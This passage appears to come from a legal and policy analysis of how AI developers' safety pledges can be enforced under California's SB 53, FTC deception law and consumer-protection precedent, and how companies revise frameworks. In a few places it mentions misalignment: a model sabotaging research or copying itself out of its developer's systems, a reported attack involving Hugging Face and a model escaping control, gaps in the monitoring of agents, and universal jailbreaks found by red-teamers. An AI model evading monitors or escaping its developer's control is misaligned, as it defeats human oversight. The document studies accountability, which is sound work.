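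Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, makes a more moderate case. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said at a debate reported by Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. (Preemption means federal law overriding state law.) He cares whether companies face one consistent set of rules. His group's economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

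The patchwork argument is weaker against frontier safety laws than against state AI laws in general. New York copied most of its text from California, and both states let a company use one framework everywhere. The laws differ on details such as incident-reporting deadlines, but those differences cost little to a company with $500 million in revenue. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He objects to stopping the states before Congress has acted, and said of the June draft's three-year freeze on state laws that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

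### Federal attempts to override SB 53

Congress has so far declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, and an attempt to block the laws through the annual defence bill also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order did not itself cancel any state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to cancel state laws.

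The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law on discrimination by automated systems. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The suits therefore set no precedent for SB 53, but they may have shown other states that a federal lawsuit can lead a state to change its law without a judgment.

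The FRONTIER Act is the most direct threat to SB 53. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the bill's targets. California might argue that SB 53 imposes nothing new because it is already in force, but the sponsors' stated aim would weaken that argument.

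Losing SB 53 in this way would not end enforcement in California, because state attorneys general who opted in could sue under the federal act, which has higher penalties. But if the federal government sued over breaches of the verification duties, its lawsuit would block or pause a state's case over the same violations. A federal government friendly to the company could therefore take control of the case.

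Supporters of stronger law disagree about whether to accept such a trade. Brad Carson, who leads the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn the states' minimum into a federal maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

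On 19 November Trahan proposed a version that would override only state laws less protective than the federal act. She has not released its text. The federal act would demand more of a company's framework than SB 53 does, but as introduced it treats a company as "large" only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company with $600 million in revenue and lower spending would have to follow its framework under SB 53 but not under the federal act. A court deciding whether SB 53 is less protective would need to choose whether to compare the laws as a whole or duty by duty.

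### The FTC's proposed policy statement

Trump's order also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state AI laws. On 1 July 2026 the FTC's two commissioners voted to seek comments on a proposed statement. Its argument, as the law firm Steptoe and Covington's blog Inside Privacy (2026) describe it, has four steps:

1. Companies market AI systems as tools for solving problems, so customers reasonably expect answers as accurate as the technology allows.
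2. A developer that deliberately steers answers towards some other goal, without telling customers, is probably deceiving them. An honest error is different.
3. The developer's reason does not matter, so it may be deceiving customers even if it changes the answers to comply with a state law.
4. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with federal law, which overrides it.

The FTC's example was Colorado's law on discrimination. If a developer adjusts a lender's AI system so that its predictions of who will repay a loan do not disadvantage one group, the FTC would ask whether the lender knew that the system had a goal other than accuracy.

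TechFreedom, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, attacked the fourth step in March 2026, before the FTC published its text. Its letter, *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), pointed out that the FTC Act does not expressly override any state law, and that courts have upheld state consumer-protection rules unless they conflict so directly with federal law that the two cannot both stand. It added that none of the 13 consumer-protection cases on AI listed by the FTC appeared to have ended in a ruling on the merits, so the agency had little settled law to summarise.

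The proposal itself weakens the claim of conflict. The FTC accepts that a clear and prominent notice can change what customers expect, so a company could obey the state law, tell its customers about the adjustment, and break neither law.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) also objected on free-speech grounds. They argued that deciding how a model should answer is an expressive choice, like a newspaper's editing. They said an agency that judges whether those answers are accurate enough would be acting as an arbiter of truth, and compulsory disclaimers would add forced speech. But the groups accepted that the FTC has "ample authority over AI companies' data practices, security representations, billing, and marketing claims". That authority would cover a false claim that outsiders had tested a model, so the groups' objection does not protect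 a developer that breaks a safety pledge.

The proposal would have little effect on SB 53 even if a court adopted its reasoning, because SB 53 does not prescribe a model's answers. A developer may make its model refuse questions about nerve agents because of its framework, but users can see the refusal and the framework is public.

The FTC has not finalized the statement. Comments closed on 31 July, and the agency had given no date for a decision when PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reported on it. Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as a proposal at the end of November.

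### Whether a law can force a company to publish its safety policy

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts readily allow laws that make a business disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells, such as the ingredients of a food. They are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion.

The most serious precedent against SB 53 is *X Corp. v. Bonta*. AB 587, a 2022 California law, required large social media companies to post their terms of service and report twice a year to the Attorney General. The reports had to include whether and how a company defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories, and how it had enforced its rules on them. X Corp. sued. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that these reports probably violated the First Amendment because they made a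 company state its views on politically divisive questions. The court thought California could have informed users less intrusively, for example by making companies disclose whether they moderated a category without having to define it. The state settled in February 2025 and gave up enforcing those parts of the law.

A developer could make the same argument about SB 53. To describe its thresholds for catastrophic risk, the developer has to say which capabilities it considers dangerous, and people in the industry disagree sharply about that. The ruling also weakens the defence that SB 53 only requires transparency, since the Ninth Circuit applied its strictest test to a transparency law.

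California would have good grounds to reply that a threshold for help with nerve agents describes how a company handles a hazard in its own product, and is less politically charged than a definition of racism. The state also has a stronger reason to demand the information when the danger is mass death. But the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in California, and a judge could uphold the duty to report a completed test while striking down the duty to explain what counts as an acceptable risk.

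xAI has brought a similar challenge to AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train it. xAI sued in December 2025, days before the law took effect. It argued that California was forcing it to speak and taking its trade secrets without compensation, and that the law was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and rejected its suggestion that no consumer could make use of the information.

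That provisional ruling helps California defend SB 53's transparency reports, which also consist largely of facts about a product. It helps less with the frameworks, because they also contain judgements. The trade-secret argument would be harder to make against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets.

Neither case protects a company that breaks a pledge it chose to publish. Even if a court struck down SB 53's duty to publish a framework, California could still sue a developer under the Unfair Competition Law for misleading customers about its safety tests, because the state would be punishing a false statement rather than compelling speech.

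## Whether a pledge is specific enough to be broken

A state can punish a false safety statement only if the statement is specific enough to be false. Most of what developers publish falls between a vague boast about caring for safety and a checkable claim about a particular test. Courts have treated such statements differently depending on their wording and the law under which the case was brought.

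### Fact, puffery and aspiration

A factual claim is one that a court can find true or false, such as a claim that a company makes its staff use complex passwords. In *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company* (2024), Judge Deahl of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals distinguished two types of puffery, or empty sales talk. The first is a boast so vague that it can only be an opinion, such as the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The second is an exaggeration that nobody believes, such as Red Bull's claim that it gives people wings.

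A company can lose the protection of the puffery rule by adding detail. A federal appeals court treated Papa John's slogan as puffery on its own, but not once the company had combined it with comparisons between its dough and sauce and Pizza Hut's. The comparisons implied that Papa John's methods produced a better pizza, and the company could not show any measurable difference. Similarly, a developer could call itself the most careful AI company with little legal risk, but the risk would increase if it put the phrase beside a chart comparing its tests with a competitor's.

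An aspiration states what a company hopes to achieve. Missing the goal does not make the statement false, but announcing the goal can imply that the company intends to pursue it. Deahl quoted an English judge's remark from 1885 that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". Deahl's example was a husband who assures his wife that he will do what it takes to lose weight but never intends to change his diet. She could fairly say he had misled her, though not merely because he failed to lose weight.

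A plaintiff suing over a pledge such as "we aim to have outsiders test our models" would need evidence about the company's plans. An internal decision to skip outside testing, made before the company published the pledge, would be strong evidence against the company. Evidence that the company had looked for testers without success would help its defense.

### SolarWinds and Hewlett-Packard

SolarWinds sells network management software. In October 2023, after hackers had hidden malicious code in one of its products, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds and Brown had misled investors in a "Security Statement" on the company's website and in blog posts, press releases and official filings, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims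 Against SolarWinds* (2024).

In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York allowed the SEC's fraud claim over SolarWinds' Security Statement to continue and dismissed most of its other claims. The statement described particular controls, including limits on employees' access to the company's systems and rules requiring complex passwords. The SEC alleged that many employees had far more access than they needed and that some passwords were weak. The descriptions were specific enough for a court to compare them with those allegations.

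SolarWinds had been much less precise elsewhere. In a December 2019 press release, it said it was committed "to high security standards, which its partners rely on". The judge called this and similar statements puffery because they lacked the detail a reasonable investor would rely on, according to McDermott's *SEC Faces Headwinds in SolarWinds Cybersecurity Litigation*. He rejected the claims over Brown's blog posts and podcasts for the same reason. The law firm Fenwick wrote that he considered the posts and podcasts too generic to express any objective fact.

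The surviving claim never reached trial, and no court decided whether the Security Statement was false. On 20 November 2025 the SEC and the defendants agreed to dismiss the case with prejudice, so the SEC cannot bring it again. The agency said only that it was exercising its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case (SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025)).

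In 2017, the Ninth Circuit ruled against Hewlett-Packard shareholders who had sued over the company's code of ethics. The chief executive, Mark Hurd, had publicly promoted the code and then resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation found that he had broken it. The shareholders argued that by publishing the code, the company had implied that he was following it. The judges held that such a code is aspirational, because it describes how employees ought to behave and does not promise that they always will. They feared that the shareholders' theory would turn almost any executive misconduct into securities fraud.

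The judges also doubted that investors would care about the code's publication, because federal rules required it. An AI developer could make a similar argument about its safety framework now that SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. The argument would be weaker if the developer had used the framework to attract customers, and it would not help against a charge of violating SB 53 itself.

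### Coca-Cola's sustainability claims

The Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued Coca-Cola in the District of Columbia, alleging that the company presents itself as working towards sustainability while generating 2.9 million metric tons of plastic waste a year. Two of the disputed statements set firm targets of making all packaging recyclable by 2025 and using at least 50% recycled material in it by 2030. Others, such as "Scaling sustainability solutions and partnering with others is a focus of ours", were as vague as anything in the SolarWinds press release.

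The trial judge dismissed the case. He thought that the statements were aspirations, that they concerned the company's values rather than its goods, and that Earth Island could not combine many separate remarks into one misrepresentation. In August 2024 the Court of Appeals reversed him on all three points.

The court accepted that a reasonable customer would expect Coca-Cola to be taking the steps needed to meet its targets, and Earth Island alleged that the company was not. For the vaguer statements, the court reasoned that companies would be unlikely to work so hard on a green image if it did not affect shoppers. It also held that statements can mislead in combination, as long as consumers are likely to see them together and the plaintiff does not take them out of context.

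The ruling decided only whether the case could proceed, not whether Coca-Cola had misled anyone. Deahl acknowledged that consumers might dismiss "more sustainable" as corporate jargon. Earth Island would have to prove that they did not, perhaps with a survey.

### How much depends on the statute

The SEC and Hewlett-Packard's shareholders relied on securities law, so they had to prove knowledge or recklessness to establish fraud. Plaintiffs have to prove much less under the District of Columbia's Consumer Protection Procedures Act, which covers any material misrepresentation with a "tendency to mislead", including one made through "innuendo and ambiguity". Earth Island did not need to prove that Coca-Cola intended to deceive or that any customer was deceived.

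The court also refused to follow a stricter federal ruling on false advertising. A bakery had sold bread in Utah as "local" although it made the bread in other states, some of it possibly as far away as Alaska. The Tenth Circuit overturned a jury's verdict against the bakery because nobody could verify what "local" meant. Deahl replied that a word can have a range of meanings and still exclude some things. A football fan in Washington who claims to support the "local" team has misled people if he follows the Los Angeles Rams. By the same reasoning, experts could argue over which tests are rigorous, but a developer that advertised "rigorous testing" and ran no tests would have no defence.

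The wording of a statement matters as well as the statute. Judge Engelmayer applied the same law to all of SolarWinds' statements and allowed only the claim based on the detailed one to proceed. A claim based on a precise description of current practice should survive an early challenge under either kind of law, but one based on a general reassurance probably needs a consumer statute as broad as the District's. California's Unfair Competition Law, which also requires no proof of intent, is closer to that statute than to securities law. Deahl also cited a Ninth Circuit ruling that judges should dismiss cases under the reasonable-consumer test only in "rare situations".

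The District's law also lets a public-interest group sue on consumers' behalf if it has a sufficient connection to their interests. An AI safety group could try to sue a developer that makes misleading statements to District residents, without waiting for an attorney general. The group would have to connect the statements to the developer's goods or services. The court treated the manufacture and recycling of a bottle as part of the product, so by analogy the testing of a chatbot before sale should count too. Statements about an internal experiment on a model that the company never intends to sell would be harder to connect to a product.

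### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

To penalise a developer for breaking its framework under SB 53, the Attorney General has to show what the framework required. A February 2026 dispute over one OpenAI model was about what OpenAI's framework required.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February. It was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets (OpenAI, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the framework bars the release of a High model until the company has safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page for software developers also says the framework "requires additional safeguards" for such a model.

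These safeguards can address two dangers. One is misuse by customers, and OpenAI described extensive measures against it, including training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring conversations for signs of an attack. The dispute concerned the other danger, misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

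The Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for any model rated High in cybersecurity, with no further condition. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

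OpenAI read the framework as requiring those safeguards for an internal deployment only if high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning an ability to work independently for long periods. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that safeguards were necessary "for any internal deployment classified as High capability in cybersecurity". It promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

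How the framework is read will probably decide the case, because OpenAI conceded much of the rest. It was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. If the Midas Project's reading is right, the Attorney General could build much of his case from OpenAI's own document.

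If OpenAI is right, he would also have to show that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, a conclusion its internal experts confirmed. But OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

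The system card contains evidence for both sides. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI said that the results of its simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, a security company, separately tested it on multi-stage attacks. "Improved" autonomy may also fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind, and no one could check this because the company had not published a threshold.

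Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not accept that the framework was ambiguous. He thought OpenAI was blaming the wording instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. OpenAI's concession at least makes the Midas Project's reading reasonable. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, and there is a good argument for doing the same here, since OpenAI alone chose the words and could have clarified them before the launch. OpenAI could answer that a court should not penalise a company for breaking an unclear rule. SB 53's good-faith exception would not settle the matter, because it covers only statements.

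OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the later attack on Hugging Face. That attack shows that the danger of a model escaping its developer's control was real, but not what the framework required in February.

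### Testable facts, conditional duties and hedges

Developers' safety documents contain three kinds of wording that matter for enforcement. A testable statement of fact describes what the company does now. A conditional duty requires the company to act if something happens, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of capability. A hedge leaves the company free not to act.

The table sorts promises that several developers share, taken from the Seoul commitments and from the early Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks that METR compared. It also sorts wording from OpenAI's system card, which explains how the company applied its framework to one model.

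| Wording or promise | Kind | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Codex in the cloud runs with "network access disabled by default" | Testable fact | A new task, on default settings, that reaches an outside website |
| OpenAI: monitoring covers "all internal Codex usage using standard scaffolds" | Testable fact | Logs of such a session that the monitoring system never received |
| Fortune on OpenAI's framework: safeguards come before the release of a High model | Conditional duty | A High rating, and a release date earlier than the date the safeguards began working |
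| OpenAI: frequent users of risky cyber functions "must verify identity" to keep advanced access | Conditional duty | Account records of a frequent user who kept that access without verification |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: halt development and deployment if safeguards fall short | Conditional duty | An internal finding that safeguards fell short, followed by more training or a release |
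| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: intend to explore outside oversight | Hedge | Evidence that a company had no such intention when it published the promise |
| Seoul companies: use outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Hedge | Little short of an internal admission that an evaluation was appropriate and the company skipped it |
| OpenAI: "may" warn, restrict or ban an account that misuses Codex | Hedge | Nothing, because the company can do none of these and still keep its word |

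Even a testable claim may cover less than a reader expects. The February monitoring claim does not cover staff who use a non-standard scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. If California relied on that claim to support its allegation that OpenAI overstated its monitoring, OpenAI could reply that the agents in the July test were not using Codex through a standard scaffold. It could also say it had already disclosed that this monitoring could not prevent harm.

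A conditional duty is weak if the company decides whether the condition has been met. OpenAI decides whether a model is High in cybersecurity, and as a precaution it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote without that caveat that the model "hits 'high'". A less cautious company could wait for definitive proof and have no duty in the meantime. The promise to halt development has the same weakness, because an outsider would need an internal document to prove that the company knew its safeguards had fallen short.

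Some words make a duty look firmer than it is. OpenAI says that its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex met this standard. Testers hired to attack one of the monitoring systems had found six complete universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably defeat a safeguard across many requests, in 1,375 hours of work. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that it did not need to delay the release over the flaws its testers had found, because it had other layers of protection and would fix the flaws later.

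A court could easily establish whether the advisory group made its finding before the launch. It would be much more reluctant to decide that six jailbreaks were too many, because the framework's standard doesn't give a number. The Attorney General would have a better chance of winning if internal records showed that the group had never seen the test results, or that its members had concluded the safeguards were inadequate and managers had overruled them.

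Hedges matter less in a deception case than under SB 53. A developer that promises only to "explore" outside oversight takes on almost no duty, so it can hardly violate SB 53 by doing nothing. But if it advertised its interest in outside oversight after privately deciding against such oversight, a plaintiff could argue, as Earth Island did against Coca-Cola, that the developer had misrepresented its present intentions.

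## Whether companies can change or weaken a pledge before it binds them

In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI promised to make its framework clearer in future versions. A company that controls the text of its pledge can also use the next version to promise less. Statutes and settlements mostly show what the law allows, but there is little evidence on how companies respond to the threat of enforcement, including whether it encourages them to weaken their pledges.

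### Amending a framework under SB 53

Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a large frontier developer can change its framework without anyone's approval. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 sets no test for the justification, so a developer could apparently write only that its competitors do less. The new version must still address the ten required subjects, but it can promise less on each.

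The 30-day period also creates a timing problem. Suppose a framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every model for hacking ability. On 1 March the company replaces this with a promise to test internally. It releases a model on 8 March without the outside test, and publishes the new framework on 30 March. The company would say that it changed the rule before the release and published the change on time. The Attorney General could reply that SB 53 requires a company to publish the framework it follows, and that on 8 March the published one still promised an outside test. The statute does not settle the point, but the Attorney General's reading seems better, because otherwise a company could excuse almost any breach by pointing to a recent change that nobody outside had seen.

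SB 53 limits amendments in a few other ways. A new version does not excuse a breach of the old one. A company that says it dropped a test because the test was unreliable, when it did so to meet a launch date, may have made an unlawful false statement. A framework must also describe how the company updates it, so a company that promises to get its board's approval for changes would break the law by skipping that step. These limits do not stop a company from openly lowering its standard. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it ensures that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", which accurately describes how far the rule goes.

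### Updates under the EU code

The EU code is stricter because a signatory's framework must meet an outside standard. Signatories commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" framework and keeping it updated, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) allows less advanced methods where they can conclusively rule out systemic risk. For each update, the company must write a changelog explaining what changed and why, and must send the update to the AI Office.

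A signatory that dropped outside testing from its framework would therefore still have to meet the code's requirement for outside evaluators, unless an exception applied. It could not amend that requirement by itself. A company could leave the code, or refuse to sign it as Meta did, but the AI Act's duties would still apply.

This standard's weakness is that "state of the art" depends partly on what leading developers do. If most of them abandoned a costly test, a signatory could argue that the test was no longer part of the state of the art. The Commission could answer that the phrase refers to the best methods available, whether or not companies use them.

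### Gateway Learning and people who relied on the old promise

American consumer law sometimes stops a company from applying a new policy to people who dealt with it under the old one. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, said on its website that it did not "sell, rent or loan" customers' personal information without their explicit consent (FTC complaint, 2004). In June 2003 the company posted a new policy that allowed sharing with third parties. It then applied this policy to information it had collected under the old one, without further notice to customers.

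The FTC called this its first case over a material change to a privacy policy. It alleged that applying the change to old information was unfair, partly because customers would receive unwanted direct mail. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,600 it had earned from renting the data. The order from the FTC (2004) barred Gateway from applying a material change to information it already held unless the customer expressly opted in. Gateway could still apply the new policy to information it collected afterwards.

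This solution worked because Gateway could sort its records by date and treat the older ones differently. An AI developer usually cannot divide its safety precautions that way. If it drops outside testing in 2026, it cannot test the next model only for customers who joined in 2025. Those customers can also stop using the model, whereas Gateway's customers could not take back information they had already shared. Most of the people an untested model puts at risk may never have dealt with the developer, so it could not ask for their consent.

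A business that has paid for a year's access would have a better argument. If it chose the developer because of a promise to have outsiders test each new model, and the developer dropped the promise after six months, an enforcer could ask for a refund or for the tests to continue until the year ended. A contract that attached a dated copy of the framework would protect the business more reliably.

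### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer quotes the original text as saying that the policy's system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up.

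Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one:

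- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

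Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not have enough information to know whether either situation applies. An enforcer would have the same difficulty, and would also need internal documents showing what Anthropic believed about its lead.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one company cannot control the overall risk. If it paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

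In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that its danger thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the safeguards needed for later models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

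Anthropic had left the requirements for its most dangerous future models largely undefined, so it could have kept the word "pause" but made it meaningless. An open change at least tells customers and legislators what they can no longer rely on. But the argument about competitors would justify dropping almost any burdensome promise, and a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are not pausing. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Legally, though, replacing a promise before the duty to pause arises is different from breaking it, and Anthropic had always described the policy as open to revision.

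Version 3.0 also added a duty to publish a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months. Its governance rules are similar to the previous version's. An outsider must check about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, which is stricter than the 30 days SB 53 allows. A later update let the trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). Outsiders can check these duties more easily than the old promise to pause, but a company could perform all of them and still release a dangerous model.

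### OpenAI's clause about rival developers

OpenAI did not have to remove a promise to gain similar freedom, because it wrote an exception into OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The exception applies if another developer develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower the safeguards that it requires for the same kind of capability, on three conditions:

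1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. Its conditions are more demanding than SB 53's, which would let a company cut its safeguards without comparing itself to anyone. But if a rival released a model with almost no protection against misuse, OpenAI could satisfy the third condition with safeguards only slightly better. The first condition would then be the real limit, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. A company that used the clause properly would be following its framework, so an enforcer could not treat the lower safeguards as a breach.

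The framework also left its most demanding standard unspecified. When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that in August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time. Its *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. A company that postpones the details of a standard can write them after it knows which model has to meet them.

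### Separate documents for the law

Both companies have also separated their voluntary policies from the documents they use to comply with SB 53. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the statute and says its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework for SB 53, while the Preparedness Framework continues alongside it.

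SB 53's rule on amendments therefore probably did not apply when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it probably would not apply if OpenAI weakened the Preparedness Framework. California could argue that both voluntary policies count as frameworks whatever the companies call them, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The companies would answer that the statute requires one framework and that each of them has published one. SB 53's ban on false statements does cover the voluntary policies, because it applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

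OpenAI's two documents cover many of the same dangers, so comparing their wording can show whether the company promises less where its promises are legally enforceable.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes harms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
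| A model at the highest level of hacking ability | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards | Do not deploy if the remaining risk is unacceptable; the rule on mitigations has no express duty to halt development |
| A model one level below that | Safeguards against misuse before external release, and against misalignment before large-scale internal use | "Appropriate" mitigations, tailored to the model and its deployment |
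| Manipulation of people | Left to other policies | Covered, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" |

The document written for regulators covers smaller harms and more subjects, but its duties are less definite. We would expect this if lawyers had removed wording that could create liability. An innocent explanation is also possible, because the Frontier Governance Framework doubles as the public summary of a fuller document that OpenAI keeps for the EU code, and a summary would leave out detail.

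### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risk. The developer could write "an outside laboratory will test every model before release" or "we use outside experts where appropriate". Either would probably satisfy the statute, but only the first exposes the developer to a penalty of up to $1 million if it misses a test. The developer gains little legally from being precise, so it will tend to choose the hedged version.

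Other pressures push companies toward more specific pledges. A bank choosing between two AI agents may want a specific assurance, New York will require frameworks to describe their subjects "in detail", and the EU code requires measurable risk tiers. Vaguer wording is a loss only if the company would have kept the precise promise, and a modest promise that a company keeps because the state can enforce it may protect people better than an ambitious one it can ignore.

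Privacy policies offer mixed evidence. In 2003, five years after the FTC's GeoCities case, Gateway still had an unqualified promise on its website not to rent data, so the threat of enforcement had not led every company to make its promises vague. Delta stated in its privacy policy that the policy created no contract, which reduced its legal force without changing what it said about data. Neither example shows how policies changed in general.

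Timing alone is weak evidence of why a company changed a pledge. In December 2024, about three months after an appeals court revived the Earth Island Institute's lawsuit against it, Coca-Cola replaced its goal of 50% recycled packaging by 2030 with one of 35% to 40% by 2035. The company may have been reacting to the lawsuit, or it may have realised that it would miss the original goal. The new target is lower but just as specific, so it does not support the claim that enforcement makes promises vaguer. Google refused to adopt the fact-checking commitments in the EU disinformation code just before the code gained legal consequences. That refusal fits the claim better, although Google may have objected to fact-checking anyway.

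AI companies were already loosening their frameworks before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's policy records several examples. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six, after admitting that it had completed its latest tests three days late. It also replaced some specific testing methods with general requirements. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. That May, when Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises. SB 53 was not yet law, so a duty to comply with it cannot explain these changes. Anthropic's stated reasons for version 3.0 of the policy do not include fear of liability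 either, though a company would have little reason to disclose that fear.

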